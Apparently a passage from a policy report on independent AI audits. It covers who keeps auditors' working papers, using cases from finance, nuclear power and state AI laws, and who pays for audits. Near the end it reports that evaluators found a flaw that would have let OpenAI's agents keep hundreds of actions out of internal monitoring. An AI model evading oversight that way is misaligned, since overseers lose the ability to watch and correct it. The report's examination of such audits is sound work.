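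The auditor's supervisors and the PCAOB's inspectors read the papers, and the SEC can demand them in an investigation. A successor auditor, advisers to the client's audit committee, and advisers to a company that wants to buy the client may also review them. Ordinary investors cannot inspect the papers, though they may obtain some in a lawsuit. The public therefore depends on the PCAOB's access, and for many years the PCAOB had none in China.

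### When China kept the papers at home

More than 200 Chinese companies had shares listed in New York in the early 2020s. American law required the companies' auditors to give US regulators access to the audit working papers. Chinese rules issued in 2009 required audit firms to keep papers created in mainland China there unless they had official permission to send them abroad. The Chinese government argued that the papers might contain state secrets.

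The conflict worsened in 2011, when Deloitte's Shanghai firm resigned as auditor of Longtop, a Chinese software company listed in New York, after finding signs of false bank records. The SEC demanded the audit papers, but Deloitte refused, saying that handing them over would break Chinese law. The Chinese regulator gave the SEC a large set of Longtop documents only about two years later. In January 2014 an administrative judge barred the Chinese affiliates of the four largest accounting firms from auditing American-listed companies for six months. The suspension never took effect because the firms settled in 2015, each paying $500,000 and agreeing to procedures for future requests.

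The settlement did not give the PCAOB access for its inspections. After the coffee chain Luckin admitted in 2020 that employees had invented about $300 million in sales, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. The Act barred a company from trading on American markets if the PCAOB had been unable to inspect its auditor for three years in a row. In December 2021 the board formally found that it lacked the access it needed in mainland China and Hong Kong.

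In August 2022 the two sides agreed that the PCAOB would choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete papers with nothing blacked out, and question the staff involved. More than 30 of its employees then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining eight audits by KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. In December the board withdrew its finding. Later that month Congress shortened the period before a trading ban from three years to two.

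In its first reports, published in May 2023, the PCAOB concluded that the auditors in seven of the eight audits had not obtained enough evidence for their opinions. Its chair said such results were not unexpected in first inspections. But investors had relied on Chinese audits for years while no inspector was able to find such faults.

The PCAOB continued its inspections and by mid-2025 had made no new finding against China. But Chinese rules still require papers produced on the mainland to stay there unless the authorities approve a transfer, so access could end if relations worsened. The trading ban gave the United States leverage that no contract between an auditor and its client could have provided. AI auditors could face a similar conflict if they stored papers in a country whose government treated a developer's models as a national security matter. An audit contract should specify where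 the papers will be kept and which country's regulators may read them.

### Confidential reports in nuclear power

A public company's financial auditor publishes an opinion, and regulators can examine the working papers behind it. INPO, the peer auditing body for American nuclear power, keeps even its reports confidential because it believes plant staff speak more frankly if their words will not appear in a newspaper. The NRC, the federal regulator, can read much of this material, which raised the question of whether the public could get it from the NRC.

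In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, part of the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the NRC for INPO reports about safety events at nuclear plants under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request a federal agency's records. INPO had given the NRC the reports voluntarily, on condition that the agency not release them without INPO's consent. The NRC refused the request under an exemption for confidential commercial information.

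Since 1974, courts had treated commercial information as confidential if releasing it would probably make it harder for the government to obtain necessary information later, or would substantially harm the supplier's competitive position. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the federal appeals court in Washington voted 7 to 4 to keep this test only for information that companies had to hand over. Information they supplied voluntarily would be confidential if they did not customarily release it to the public. INPO's reports met the new test. The dissenters, including Ruth Bader Ginsburg, wanted to keep the old test for both kinds of information.

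The Supreme Court went further in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about food-stamp sales at individual shops, and rejected the requirement of substantial competitive harm. Commercial information is now confidential at least if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private. The Court left open whether the promise is necessary. Because the ruling also applies to compulsory submissions, the distinction drawn in *Critical Mass* has lost most of its importance.

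People who request information can also cite a 2016 law that lets an agency withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest protected by the exemption, or if another law forbids disclosure. A federal appeals court in New York ruled in 2022 that, for commercial information, the harm must be to the supplier's commercial or financial interests. An agency might struggle to show such harm from releasing a ten-year-old audit of a discontinued AI model.

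The Act also does not cover papers that an agency never receives. In 1980 the Supreme Court held that the raw data of a federally funded diabetes study were not government records, because no agency had obtained them from the private researchers. If a government office read an AI auditor's papers at the auditor's premises and took no copies, the public would probably have no right to request them from that office.

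Secrecy has worked fairly well for INPO because the NRC has its own inspectors at every plant and can close a plant without INPO's help. An AI auditor's papers would often be the only independent record of what happened inside a developer. Keeping them from the public may still be justified, but keeping them from a regulator or an accident investigator would be much harder to defend.

### Four possible custodians

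The working papers could stay with the auditor or the developer, or go to a public authority or an escrow agent. An escrow agent is a neutral company that holds something and releases it only under agreed conditions. Software customers already use escrow agents to hold a supplier's source code in case the supplier goes bankrupt.

| Custodian | Theft | Trade secrets | Tampering | Legal privilege | Later review |
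|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | No additional copy to steal | Stay inside the company | The company can alter or delete evidence about itself | Easiest to protect, and to claim too broadly | Needs the company's cooperation or a court order |
| Auditor | A second target, perhaps with several clients' secrets | Depend on contracts and separate teams | The auditor can improve a weak file afterwards | The developer may lose protection for legal advice that it shares | Good while the auditor exists |
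| Escrow agent | Low risk if the file is encrypted and the key is elsewhere | The agent cannot read them | Hard after deposit, but a false file stays false | Uncertain; depends on the terms | Good if the release conditions are clear |
| Public authority | One target for the whole industry's secrets | Depend on secrecy laws | The developer and auditor cannot alter its copy | Sharing may end protection against other parties | Strong if the authority has investigators |

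The main argument for letting the developer hold the papers is security, since it already has the secrets and probably has better defences than a small nonprofit. But the papers may contain the best evidence of the developer's own mistakes, and, as at Andersen, a routine deletion policy can destroy that evidence before anyone orders a cover-up.

Governments can punish leaks and compel answers, but they are not reliably secure either. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen the background-check records of 21.5 million people from its personnel office. An authority that kept every frontier developer's audit papers would attract equally capable hackers.

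Legal privilege complicates all four choices. American courts protect legal advice and some documents prepared for litigation from disclosure. A company that shows both to an outside auditor usually loses protection for the advice but may keep it for the litigation documents. Auditors' own papers have much weaker protection. In 1984 the Supreme Court allowed the tax authorities to obtain working papers from the accounting firm Arthur Young. It reasoned that a public auditor must be independent of its client and owes ultimate allegiance to the client's creditors and shareholders and to the investing public.

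A developer might try to avoid this by having its lawyers hire the auditor. After a 2019 breach exposed the data of about 100 million Americans, the bank Capital One argued that an outside security firm's report on the breach was protected because the bank's lawyers had directed the firm's work. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing it, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report without a lawsuit. The terms of an AI audit should state that it has a safety purpose, and legal advice should go in a separate file, so that a few privileged pages do not prevent access to the rest.

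Several parties can also share control of the papers. The auditor could encrypt a complete copy, leave it with an escrow agent, and split the key between the auditor, the developer and a public authority so that any two of them could open the file. Suppose that each has a 5 per cent chance of losing its part of the key to a thief over seven years, independently of the others. (These numbers are invented.) The chance that a thief obtains at least two parts is

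3 × 0.05<sup>2</sup> × 0.95 + 0.05<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.007,

or about 0.7 per cent. If each party had a 5 per cent chance of accidentally destroying its part, the chance of losing access to the file would also be 0.7 per cent. With a single key in one place, the chance would be 5 per cent in either case. The weakness is that the developer and auditor could refuse together, so the authority would need a legal power to make one of them cooperate.

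The auditor is the best main custodian, because it has to defend its conclusion and understands its own notes. The developer could keep material too sensitive to hand over, such as model weights, under a duty to preserve it. The auditor would record a hash of each item so that a later reviewer could detect changes. An escrow copy of everything else would keep those papers available if the auditor closed, which is a serious risk for a young nonprofit.

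### METR's practice and the developer's computers

METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels, according to its February 2026 description of its security measures. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved in testing an unreleased model may know about its capabilities, when it is evaluated and which company made it. They refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and no one else at METR can generate or read its answers. For each evaluation, METR makes a secret copy of its software that other staff cannot open.

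METR also guards against less obvious leaks. Staff keep sensitive names out of calendar entries, which might appear on a screen outside a meeting room. They learn not to confirm that METR lacks access to a model, because a later refusal to comment would then reveal that it has access. New employees practise with mock questions, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses. Its technical controls include approved devices, software restrictions, automatic monitoring for suspicious activity, and security tests at least once a year. METR has a SOC 2 Type I certification, which means that an outside accountant has examined how its controls were designed at a particular date, but not whether they work over time.

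These measures protect secrets well in theory, but they do not set a rule for working papers. In its description, METR does not say how long it keeps transcripts and notes, or whether a successor, regulator or accident investigator may read them. Strict separation can also make later review harder. If the few people who know which model "playful-panda" was have left, a reviewer needs a protected list that links codenames to exact model versions.

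METR cannot rely on its own systems alone when its staff work inside a developer on company laptops, as they do at Anthropic. This arrangement makes secrets less likely to leak, but the company may be able to see what evaluators open and write. Unless the contract provides otherwise, the evaluators could also lose their notes when their access ends. The developer would then hold the working papers from its own audit, even if everyone involved considered METR the custodian.

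Evaluators could reduce this risk by sending a short record to their own organisation every day. It would list the tests they ran, the documents they read, the requests the developer refused and the hashes of their notes, but contain no technical secrets. Before leaving, they could place an encrypted copy of the full file in escrow. The developer could reasonably check the copy for customer data and model weights. If it also removed an unfavourable interview note, the daily record would at least show that the note had existed.

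### What the AI laws require

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the Illinois law with rules in California, New York and the European Union that mainly require developers to assess and disclose their risks. From 2028, the Illinois law requires an independent compliance audit every year for developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes.

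The auditor may not be able to keep many working papers. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) lets a developer restrict note-taking, copying, and the removal or retention of material, and require the auditor to read material on the premises. These restrictions must be meant to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. The developer must keep an unredacted copy of the final report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards. The Act does not explicitly require the auditor to keep working papers.

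The Act requires audits to be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards". In financial auditing, those standards require documentation that an experienced outsider could follow, and a court might hold AI auditors to something similar. But a developer could reply that the Act specifically allows it to forbid copying. Both rules can be met if the auditor may at least write down what it examined and why it reached its conclusion, and the developer keeps the originals. The Act does not require the developer to keep the logs and transcripts the auditor relied on, so the contract would have to.

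The state receives only a redacted report. The Act exempts unredacted reports and working papers from public-records requests if the state obtains them, but it creates no procedure for the state to demand them. The attorney general might obtain them in a lawsuit. The redacted report partly makes up for this limited access, because it must name the people who worked on the audit and describe their methods and the kind of information they reviewed.

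California has the clearest rule for auditors. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an AI auditor registered under the scheme that starts in 2029 must keep for at least ten years any documentation needed to show the basis of its results. The state may obtain information from the auditor when investigating an alleged violation. The audited company also receives the supporting documentation with the report. The company can pass this documentation to a new auditor, but it might also learn details of tests that the old auditor would rather keep secret.

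The companion law (text in CalMatters' *SB 813*, 2026) covers organisations the state designates as expert verifiers. The state must write rules for suspending them by January 2028, and in doing so must consider failures to maintain adequate documentation and lapses in cybersecurity. Developers do not have to hire one of these organisations, and the law sets no period for keeping audit papers.

California's *SB 53*, signed in September 2025, does not require an outside audit. Developers that redact a document they publish under it must keep the unredacted information for five years. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, does not require an audit either and has no rule on an auditor's papers. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, for as long as the model was in use plus five years.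 Amendments in 2026 replaced most of that version with duties modelled on California's.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to maintain technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. Signatories to the safety chapter of the code of practice also agree to keep detailed records of their evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after a model's release. They include any available reports from outside evaluators in their submissions if confidentiality allows it. Neither the Act nor the code specifies how long evaluators must keep their own papers.

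| Law or code | Who must keep records | Minimum period | What authorities can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer: the unredacted audit report | While the model is in use, plus five years | The redacted report |
| California AB 1405, from 2029 | Auditor: documentation behind its results | Ten years | Information needed to investigate the auditor |
| California SB 53 | Developer: unredacted versions of published documents | Five years | No audit papers, because no audit is required |
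| New York RAISE Act, as amended | No rule for auditors | None for audit papers | No audit papers, because no audit is required |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developer: technical documentation and evaluation records | Ten years under the code | The developer's documentation, on request |

The Illinois and California rules could conflict. An auditor that checks one developer for compliance with both states' laws may have to keep supporting documents for ten years in California, while the developer relies on Illinois law to stop the auditor from copying them. A contract could resolve this by letting the auditor keep its own notes and test results and requiring the developer to preserve the original evidence for the same ten years. Virginia could settle the matter in advance by making proper custody of the papers a condition of an AI auditor's licence. Transparency Coalition reports that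 a state commission is studying how to license these auditors and that legislators may consider a bill in early 2027.

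## Who pays for the audits

An audited company usually pays for its own audit. This client-pays model is easy to set up and puts the cost on the business whose conduct makes an audit necessary. But it also means the auditor is paid by a company it may have to criticise.

An auditor's other business with a client can create a much larger conflict of interest than the audit fee. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an audit firm expects $10 million in profit from auditing a client over the next five years, and a harsh report would lower its chance of keeping the client by 30 percentage points. The report would cost the firm $3 million on average (0.3 × $10 million). If the firm also expected $90 million from consulting for the same client, and would lose that work along with the audit, the average cost would be $30 million.

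An auditor may stay honest to protect its reputation, because an audit is worth little if investors distrust the firm that did it. But outsiders may not discover that an audit was lenient until the client collapses. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and about $27 million for other work for the company. After Enron failed, Congress barred the auditors of public companies from selling most kinds of consulting to their audit clients, but it left the clients paying for the audits.

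AI evaluators face the same problem. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in a CNBC interview (2026) whether an auditor would lose business after publishing an unfavourable report.

### The Gujarat trial

The best experiment on this conflict took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants must hire private environmental auditors. An auditor visits the plant three times a year, measures its air and water pollution, and reports the results to the state's pollution control board. Starting in 2009, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year trial with the board on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly chose 233 plants for a new audit system and left the other 240 under the old one, in which each plant chose and paid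 its auditor.

The new system made four main changes:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditors, so no money passed from the plant to its auditor.
3. Every auditor received the same fixed fee, which was high enough to cover proper measurements and leave a modest profit.
4. Independent engineers visited a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.

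In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more if their readings were close to those of the engineers.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (dust and soot), but the engineers' measurements put the true share at 59 per cent. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors had not really measured them. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. They evidently knew how to measure pollution, so incompetence cannot explain the false reports.

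The plants' pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system. If pollution levels followed a bell curve, a drop this size would move a plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. Most of the reduction came from the plants that polluted the most. In 2015, the state's regulator adopted random assignment for its regular audits.

The researchers introduced the main changes together, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. Random assignment might have achieved most of the improvement even if plants had still paid their auditors. The higher fee might have mattered most, because plants under the old system often paid less than thorough measurements cost. Auditors might also have become honest mainly because they expected someone to repeat their work. The bonus for accuracy began a year after the other changes, but auditors had also spent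 that year getting used to the new system. The trial also did not compare ways of raising the money for the pool.

The results are also difficult to apply to AI. A particulate reading has a legal limit, and a second engineer can check it with the same equipment. An AI evaluator can repeat a count of how often a model refuses harmful requests in much the same way. But a judgment that a developer's safeguards are adequate is much harder to re-check, and an auditor paid from a pool could still make it badly. The trial is strong evidence that the whole package can make auditors report simple facts more honestly, but weaker evidence that it can improve more complicated judgments.

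### Anthropic's money and Accenture's other business

Anthropic uses the client-pays model for Accenture's embedded evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. The announcement does not specify how much of Anthropic's investment will go to Accenture, so the $1 billion is not a figure for Accenture's fees.

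Anthropic acknowledged that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation. It decided to pay Accenture directly because the work is urgent, but would prefer pooled or government funding in the long term. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Anthropic had proposed this in a policy framework in June. The agreement is not exclusive, so Accenture can evaluate other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators.

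Accenture also helps sell Anthropic's products. TechInformed reported that the two companies announced a joint business group in December 2025, under which about 30,000 Accenture employees were to be trained on Anthropic's Claude models. The companies also launched a joint product to help corporate technology chiefs adopt AI in software development. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An evaluation that scared business customers away from Claude could therefore cost Accenture money, even if Anthropic never complained.

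Faculty, the Accenture business that leads the evaluations, has more relevant experience than a typical consulting firm. It had worked on safety with OpenAI and Anthropic before Accenture announced the acquisition in January, according to eWeek's *Accenture Expands AI Capabilities With Faculty Acquisition* (2026). The purchase was to bring more than 400 AI specialists into Accenture and make Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, Accenture's chief technology officer. In that role, Warner would have responsibilities across a company that earns money from Claude, which makes it harder to treat Faculty as a separate evaluator.

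Accenture's size gives it some protection against depending on Anthropic's fees. Its annual revenue is about $70 billion, so even if all of Anthropic's planned investment went to Accenture in fees, they would make up only about 0.3 per cent of that. Losing a client would be much harder for a small evaluator with only two or three. But the managers of Accenture's evaluation business may care more about their unit's income than the whole company's, and Anthropic could be a very large client for that unit.

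### The evaluators' open letter

On 18 September, the day Anthropic announced the agreement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports their minimum conditions: frontier developers should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it, and the evaluator should not accept payment or rewards that depend on its findings.

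Anthropic could pay Accenture a fixed fee without breaking these conditions. Accenture's other business with Anthropic is the problem, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A contract can easily rule out a bonus for a favourable report, but a consulting partnership worth more than the evaluation gives the evaluator a similar incentive.

Anthropic's case for choosing Accenture is that the firm's knowledge of how businesses use AI will improve the evaluations. The argument about expertise is reasonable, and few organisations could quickly provide a large evaluation team. But it does not resolve the concern about independence, because Accenture gained much of this knowledge through the business that creates its conflict of interest.

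A very strict rule would also be hard to apply. Most large professional firms use AI tools and help their clients install them, so a ban on all business ties could exclude nearly every firm big enough to audit several developers at once. The signatories allow for this by objecting only to "significant" business, but someone would have to define "significant".

One possible definition comes from the accountants' international code of ethics. If a listed client provides more than 15 per cent of an audit firm's total fees for two years in a row, the firm must have an outside accountant review its work. If this continues for five years, the firm must normally give up the audit. A percentage of total income would be a poor test for an evaluator like Accenture, since 15 per cent of its revenue is more than $10 billion. A better test would compare the evaluation fee with everything else the evaluator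 earns through the same developer, including sales to other customers of products built on that developer's models. An evaluator that earned several times as much from this other business would fail.

Other replies raised doubts about the alternatives to Accenture. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of entities. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, was among those who questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Even an evaluator that charges no fee can face questions about its donors and its employees' friendships.

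### METR and other ways of avoiding fees

METR, which has evaluators inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, does not accept money from AI companies or their executives. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Its total contributions in 2024 were $13.6 million, according to CNBC. The increase is large, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because donors may fulfil commitments over several years. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees.

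Because METR takes no fee from developers, it can publish a harsh report without losing income, but it still needs their goodwill for access. It also doesn't always control its own text. Tom's Guide reports that METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final version. Unpaid evaluators need contracts that protect their right to publish just as much as paid evaluators do.

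Investors can also pay. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests how well AI models perform tasks in particular industries, announced $40 million in new funding in August. It had grown from eight employees to about 30 during the year. Investors can finance an expansion faster than most charities, but they expect a profit, and AI developers are the obvious customers.

The owners of such a company may also hope to sell it to a developer. The newsletter thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four November assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. A rule against fees that depend on findings would not cover an evaluator whose owners hope for such a sale. An evaluator could promise not to sell itself to any developer it had examined in the past few years.

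### How a levy divides the cost

A levy collects money for oversight from all the companies in an industry. The usual formula is

company's share = company's weight ÷ sum of all companies' weights × budget.

The weight may be a company's sales, its number of users or anything else the collector can measure. If a company's weight is 20 and all the weights add up to 100, the company pays a fifth of the budget.

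The PCAOB, the American accounting oversight board created after Enron, divides the listed companies' part of its levy by market value (brokers pay a separate part). A company that accounts for 1 per cent of the total market value pays 1 per cent of that part, and companies worth less than $75 million pay nothing. The board's budget was about $400 million in 2025. The levy funds only the board's own work. It protects the board's inspectors from the client-pays conflict, but auditors still face that conflict because listed companies still pay them.

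Market value would be an awkward basis for dividing audit costs among AI developers. A developer with no publicly traded shares has a known value only when investors put in new money, and most of Google's market value comes from businesses other than frontier AI.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets and enforces reliability standards for the electricity grid. It divides most of its costs by electricity use, so a supplier whose customers use 2 per cent of the electricity pays about 2 per cent of the American part of the budget, and usually passes the cost on to those customers. Unlike the PCAOB's levy, this one pays for audits, because it also funds the regional bodies that audit grid companies. Some audited companies, such as power station owners with no retail customers, do not pay the levy directly. Because the levy is based on electricity use, a failed audit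 does not threaten the auditor's income. A federal regulator has to approve the budget.

INPO, the nuclear industry's peer body, similarly lives on its members' dues instead of a separate fee for each inspection.

### Europe's fee and the 2025 ruling

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online services, combines a levy with the client-pays model. It places special duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission supervises these large services and charges them an annual fee to cover the cost of supervision. The fee depends mainly on the number of users, but a company never pays more than 0.05 per cent of its worldwide net income for the previous year. A company with a profit of €10 billion would pay at most €5 million.

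A company that makes a loss pays nothing, however many users it has. The other companies have to make up the difference, which Meta considered unfair. Meta and TikTok challenged their first fees in court.

In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the two companies' fee decisions because the Commission had set out its method for counting users in decisions addressed to individual companies, when it should have used a general regulation. The Court kept the decisions in force for up to 12 months so that the Commission could correct the mistake. The ruling did not reject levies in principle, but to avoid the same mistake, a government planning an AI levy should put the rules for measuring each developer's weight into the law or a general regulation before it sends out any bills.

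The Act also requires these large services to undergo an independent audit every year, at their own expense. The money the government collects from the whole industry pays only for its own supervision. Each service chooses its auditor, whose fee may not depend on the result. The audit firm may not sell the service other work related to the audited matters in the year before or after the audit, or audit the same service for more than ten years in a row. These limits are useful, but the service can still replace an auditor it finds too strict.

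### Splitting $200 million between four developers

Suppose four AI developers have to fund audits costing $200 million a year, the same as the yearly average of Anthropic's planned investment. Their annual revenues are $50 billion, $30 billion, $15 billion and $5 billion, and they use 30, 40, 10 and 20 per cent of the group's computing power, respectively. (All these numbers are invented.) The table shows what each would pay under three rules.

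| Developer | Annual revenue | Split by revenue | Equal split | Split by compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50 billion | $100 million | $50 million | $60 million |
| B | $30 billion | $60 million | $50 million | $80 million |
| C | $15 billion | $30 million | $50 million | $20 million |
| D | $5 billion | $10 million | $50 million | $40 million |

If the developers split the cost by revenue, each pays 0.2 per cent of its revenue. An equal split would save A $50 million and B $10 million, while C and D would pay more. D would pay 1 per cent of its revenue, ten times A's rate. Large developers might welcome an equal split as a way to burden a smaller rival.

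Splitting the bill by compute instead of revenue means A and C pay less and B and D pay more. D is a young company that trains large models but sells little, so it pays four times as much as under the revenue split. One argument for this is that large training runs need a lot of auditing whether or not the resulting model sells. But auditors would have to work out how much compute each developer used before billing anyone, and a developer would save money by understating the figure. Accountants already check revenue, although a company like Google would still have to separate its AI sales from the rest.

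The revenue split also makes the pool depend heavily on A. If A refused to pay, the pool would lose half its money. To replace it, B, C and D would have to double their payments to $120 million, $60 million and $20 million. Under the equal split, if any one developer left, the pool would lose a quarter of its money and the others would each have to pay about $67 million. Under the compute split, if B, the largest payer, left, the pool would lose 40 per cent and the others would have to pay two-thirds more.

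As a compromise, the members could divide half of the budget equally and half by revenue. A would pay $75 million, B $55 million, C $40 million and D $30 million, so the largest payer would provide 37.5 per cent. A reserve large enough to fund a year of audits would also give the pool time to recover if a member left. Making the levy compulsory would protect the pool best because A could no longer leave, but A could still lobby for a smaller budget.

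The European cap would not work for this budget. To raise $200 million at no more than 0.05 per cent of net income, the four developers would need combined profits of at least

$200 million ÷ 0.0005 = $400 billion,

which is four times their total revenue. A cap based on profit would also reward a developer for spending all its income on chips.

### Koivula and Tlaie's fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Having the fund choose them is essential, because if developers still chose their own assessors, the assessors would have just as much reason to please them, even if the fund paid.

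A developer might pay 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, including data centres and chips, into a fund for audits. Its contribution would then grow with its spending. In 2025, Koivula and Tlaie calculated that each top company would pay about $10 million to $50 million, based on capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. They compared this with the average cost of a financial audit at a large American company. Donors could also add to the fund.

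Basing contributions on capital spending misses developers that rent their computing power. A company that buys $40 billion worth of chips would contribute $20 million, while a rival that rents the same chips from a cloud provider might contribute almost nothing, because accountants often treat rent as a running cost. The fund could avoid this by counting all spending on computing power, bought or rented.

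Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' joint organisation, to bring the founding members together and provide the initial money. An independent nonprofit would then run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. They expect this separation to reduce antitrust concerns about competitors pooling their money. The fund would need published criteria for choosing assessors, including experience in testing models and good computer security. Assessors would have a protected channel for reporting attempts to interfere with their work, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

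The fund would also replace assessors who had worked with the same developer for a set period. Koivula and Tlaie compare this to the United Kingdom's rule that listed companies must generally change audit firms at least every 20 years. Rotation would reduce an assessor's attachment to a developer, but in AI it would have to happen much sooner to have any effect. Few other assessors could take over, and a new team would spend time learning systems that the old team already understood.

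The fund's weakest point is that contributions would be voluntary at first, so a developer that disliked its assessor could stop paying, and the fund would have no legal way to collect. The fund would also become the main customer for many assessors, who might tailor their work to its preferences instead of the developer's. Nadella's warning about a handful of entities applies here because one office would decide which assessors grew and which closed. The fund could reduce this danger by publishing its reasons for each choice and reserving part of its budget for assessors with unusual methods.

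The plan is still the closest of the AI proposals to the Gujarat system, since it changes both who chooses the assessor and who pays. It lacks random assignment and routine re-checks, but the fund could add both. The fund could also start small, with three developers each paying $20 million a year. The total of $60 million would be enough to test whether a fund can assign assessors that the developers did not choose.

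### Donors, insurers and taxpayers

Donors can act faster than legislators, and METR's recent growth shows that they are willing to pay for a serious organisation. Koivula and Tlaie say philanthropy has filled the gap so far but is too unpredictable to fund a larger system. A donor can lose interest just after an evaluator has hired more staff. Some donors also hold shares in AI companies or have strong views about how dangerous AI is. An evaluator could partly address this by publishing the names of its large donors and their investments in AI developers, which would let readers judge complaints like Sacks's.

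Insurers have a more direct interest in accurate audits, because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. Koivula and Tlaie cite the history of steam boilers. After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners formed an association to inspect and insure boilers, the first of the German inspection bodies known as TÜV. An insurer could offer lower premiums to audited developers, which would give them a commercial reason to pay for a good audit, and could reject reports from auditors it considered lenient.

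Insurers would still give too little weight to the worst accidents. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI accident would cause $20 billion in damage, but the developer's policy pays at most $500 million. An audit that lowers the chance of the accident by one percentage point would prevent an average of $200 million in damage but save the insurer an average of only $5 million, so the insurer would have no reason to spend more than $5 million on it. A fault in a widely used model could also harm thousands of customers on the same day, whereas boilers explode one at a time. Some insurers may prefer to avoid the risk altogether, since Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurance policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

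Koivula and Tlaie want liability laws that state clearly who must pay for harm caused by advanced AI. Such laws would give developers more reason to buy insurance and reduce their risks, but no developer can pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns.

Taxpayers, who bear much of the risk, already pay for the tests by the British and American government institutes, so these testers do not need developers' fees. But a legislature can cut an agency's budget, and governments rarely pay as much as frontier developers do. Licensing private auditors would not solve the funding problem either. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that depend on large labs for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff". Under the FRONTIER Act, which Fathom helped to draft, a developer would still hire its own verifier.

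Governments can also charge companies for a public service. Since 1992, drug makers have paid the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their applications. The fee for a new drug with clinical data was about $4.7 million in fiscal year 2026. A drug maker cannot choose its reviewer or withhold the fee after a bad result. However, the law behind the fees expires every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates with the industry over targets such as review speed. This gives the companies some influence over how the agency works.

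An AI testing agency could charge for each model in the same way, but it would collect nothing for models that developers use only internally. A yearly levy would cover the cost of examining those models too.

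## What happens after a bad finding

A bad finding improves safety only if someone acts on it. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that would have let OpenAI's agents keep hundreds of their actions out of the company's internal monitoring. The evaluators gave OpenAI a 61-page report but had agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to CNA. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. The summary came out on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. The evaluators had not verified the fixes OpenAI said it had made.

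OpenAI acted on the findings, so an audit can be useful even if the auditor has little right to publish. But outsiders have only the company's word that the fixes worked.

### From draft to re-test

Under present arrangements, a developer can delay or stop a finding at almost every step.

| Step | What should happen | Who can delay or stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The auditor writes down the evidence and a conclusion | The developer, by supplying data late or refusing access |
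| Factual correction | The developer points out errors and adds missing evidence | The developer, by replying slowly or arguing over wording |
| Redaction | The two sides remove secrets and hazardous details | The developer, as far as the contract allows |
| Report to management and board | People who can change a release decision read the finding | Managers, if the auditor cannot reach the board directly |
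| Report to a public authority | Officials learn of a serious danger | The developer, through a confidentiality clause, unless a law requires the report |
| Publication | Customers and the public read the conclusion | The developer, if the auditor needs its consent; the auditor, out of caution |
| Remedy | The developer fixes the fault or holds back the model | The developer |
| Re-test | The auditor checks the fix | The developer, by not renewing access |

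According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, the researchers investigating the Hugging Face attack planned to spend two days at OpenAI but stayed for six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. If they had kept to the original plan, they would have drawn their conclusions from less complete data.

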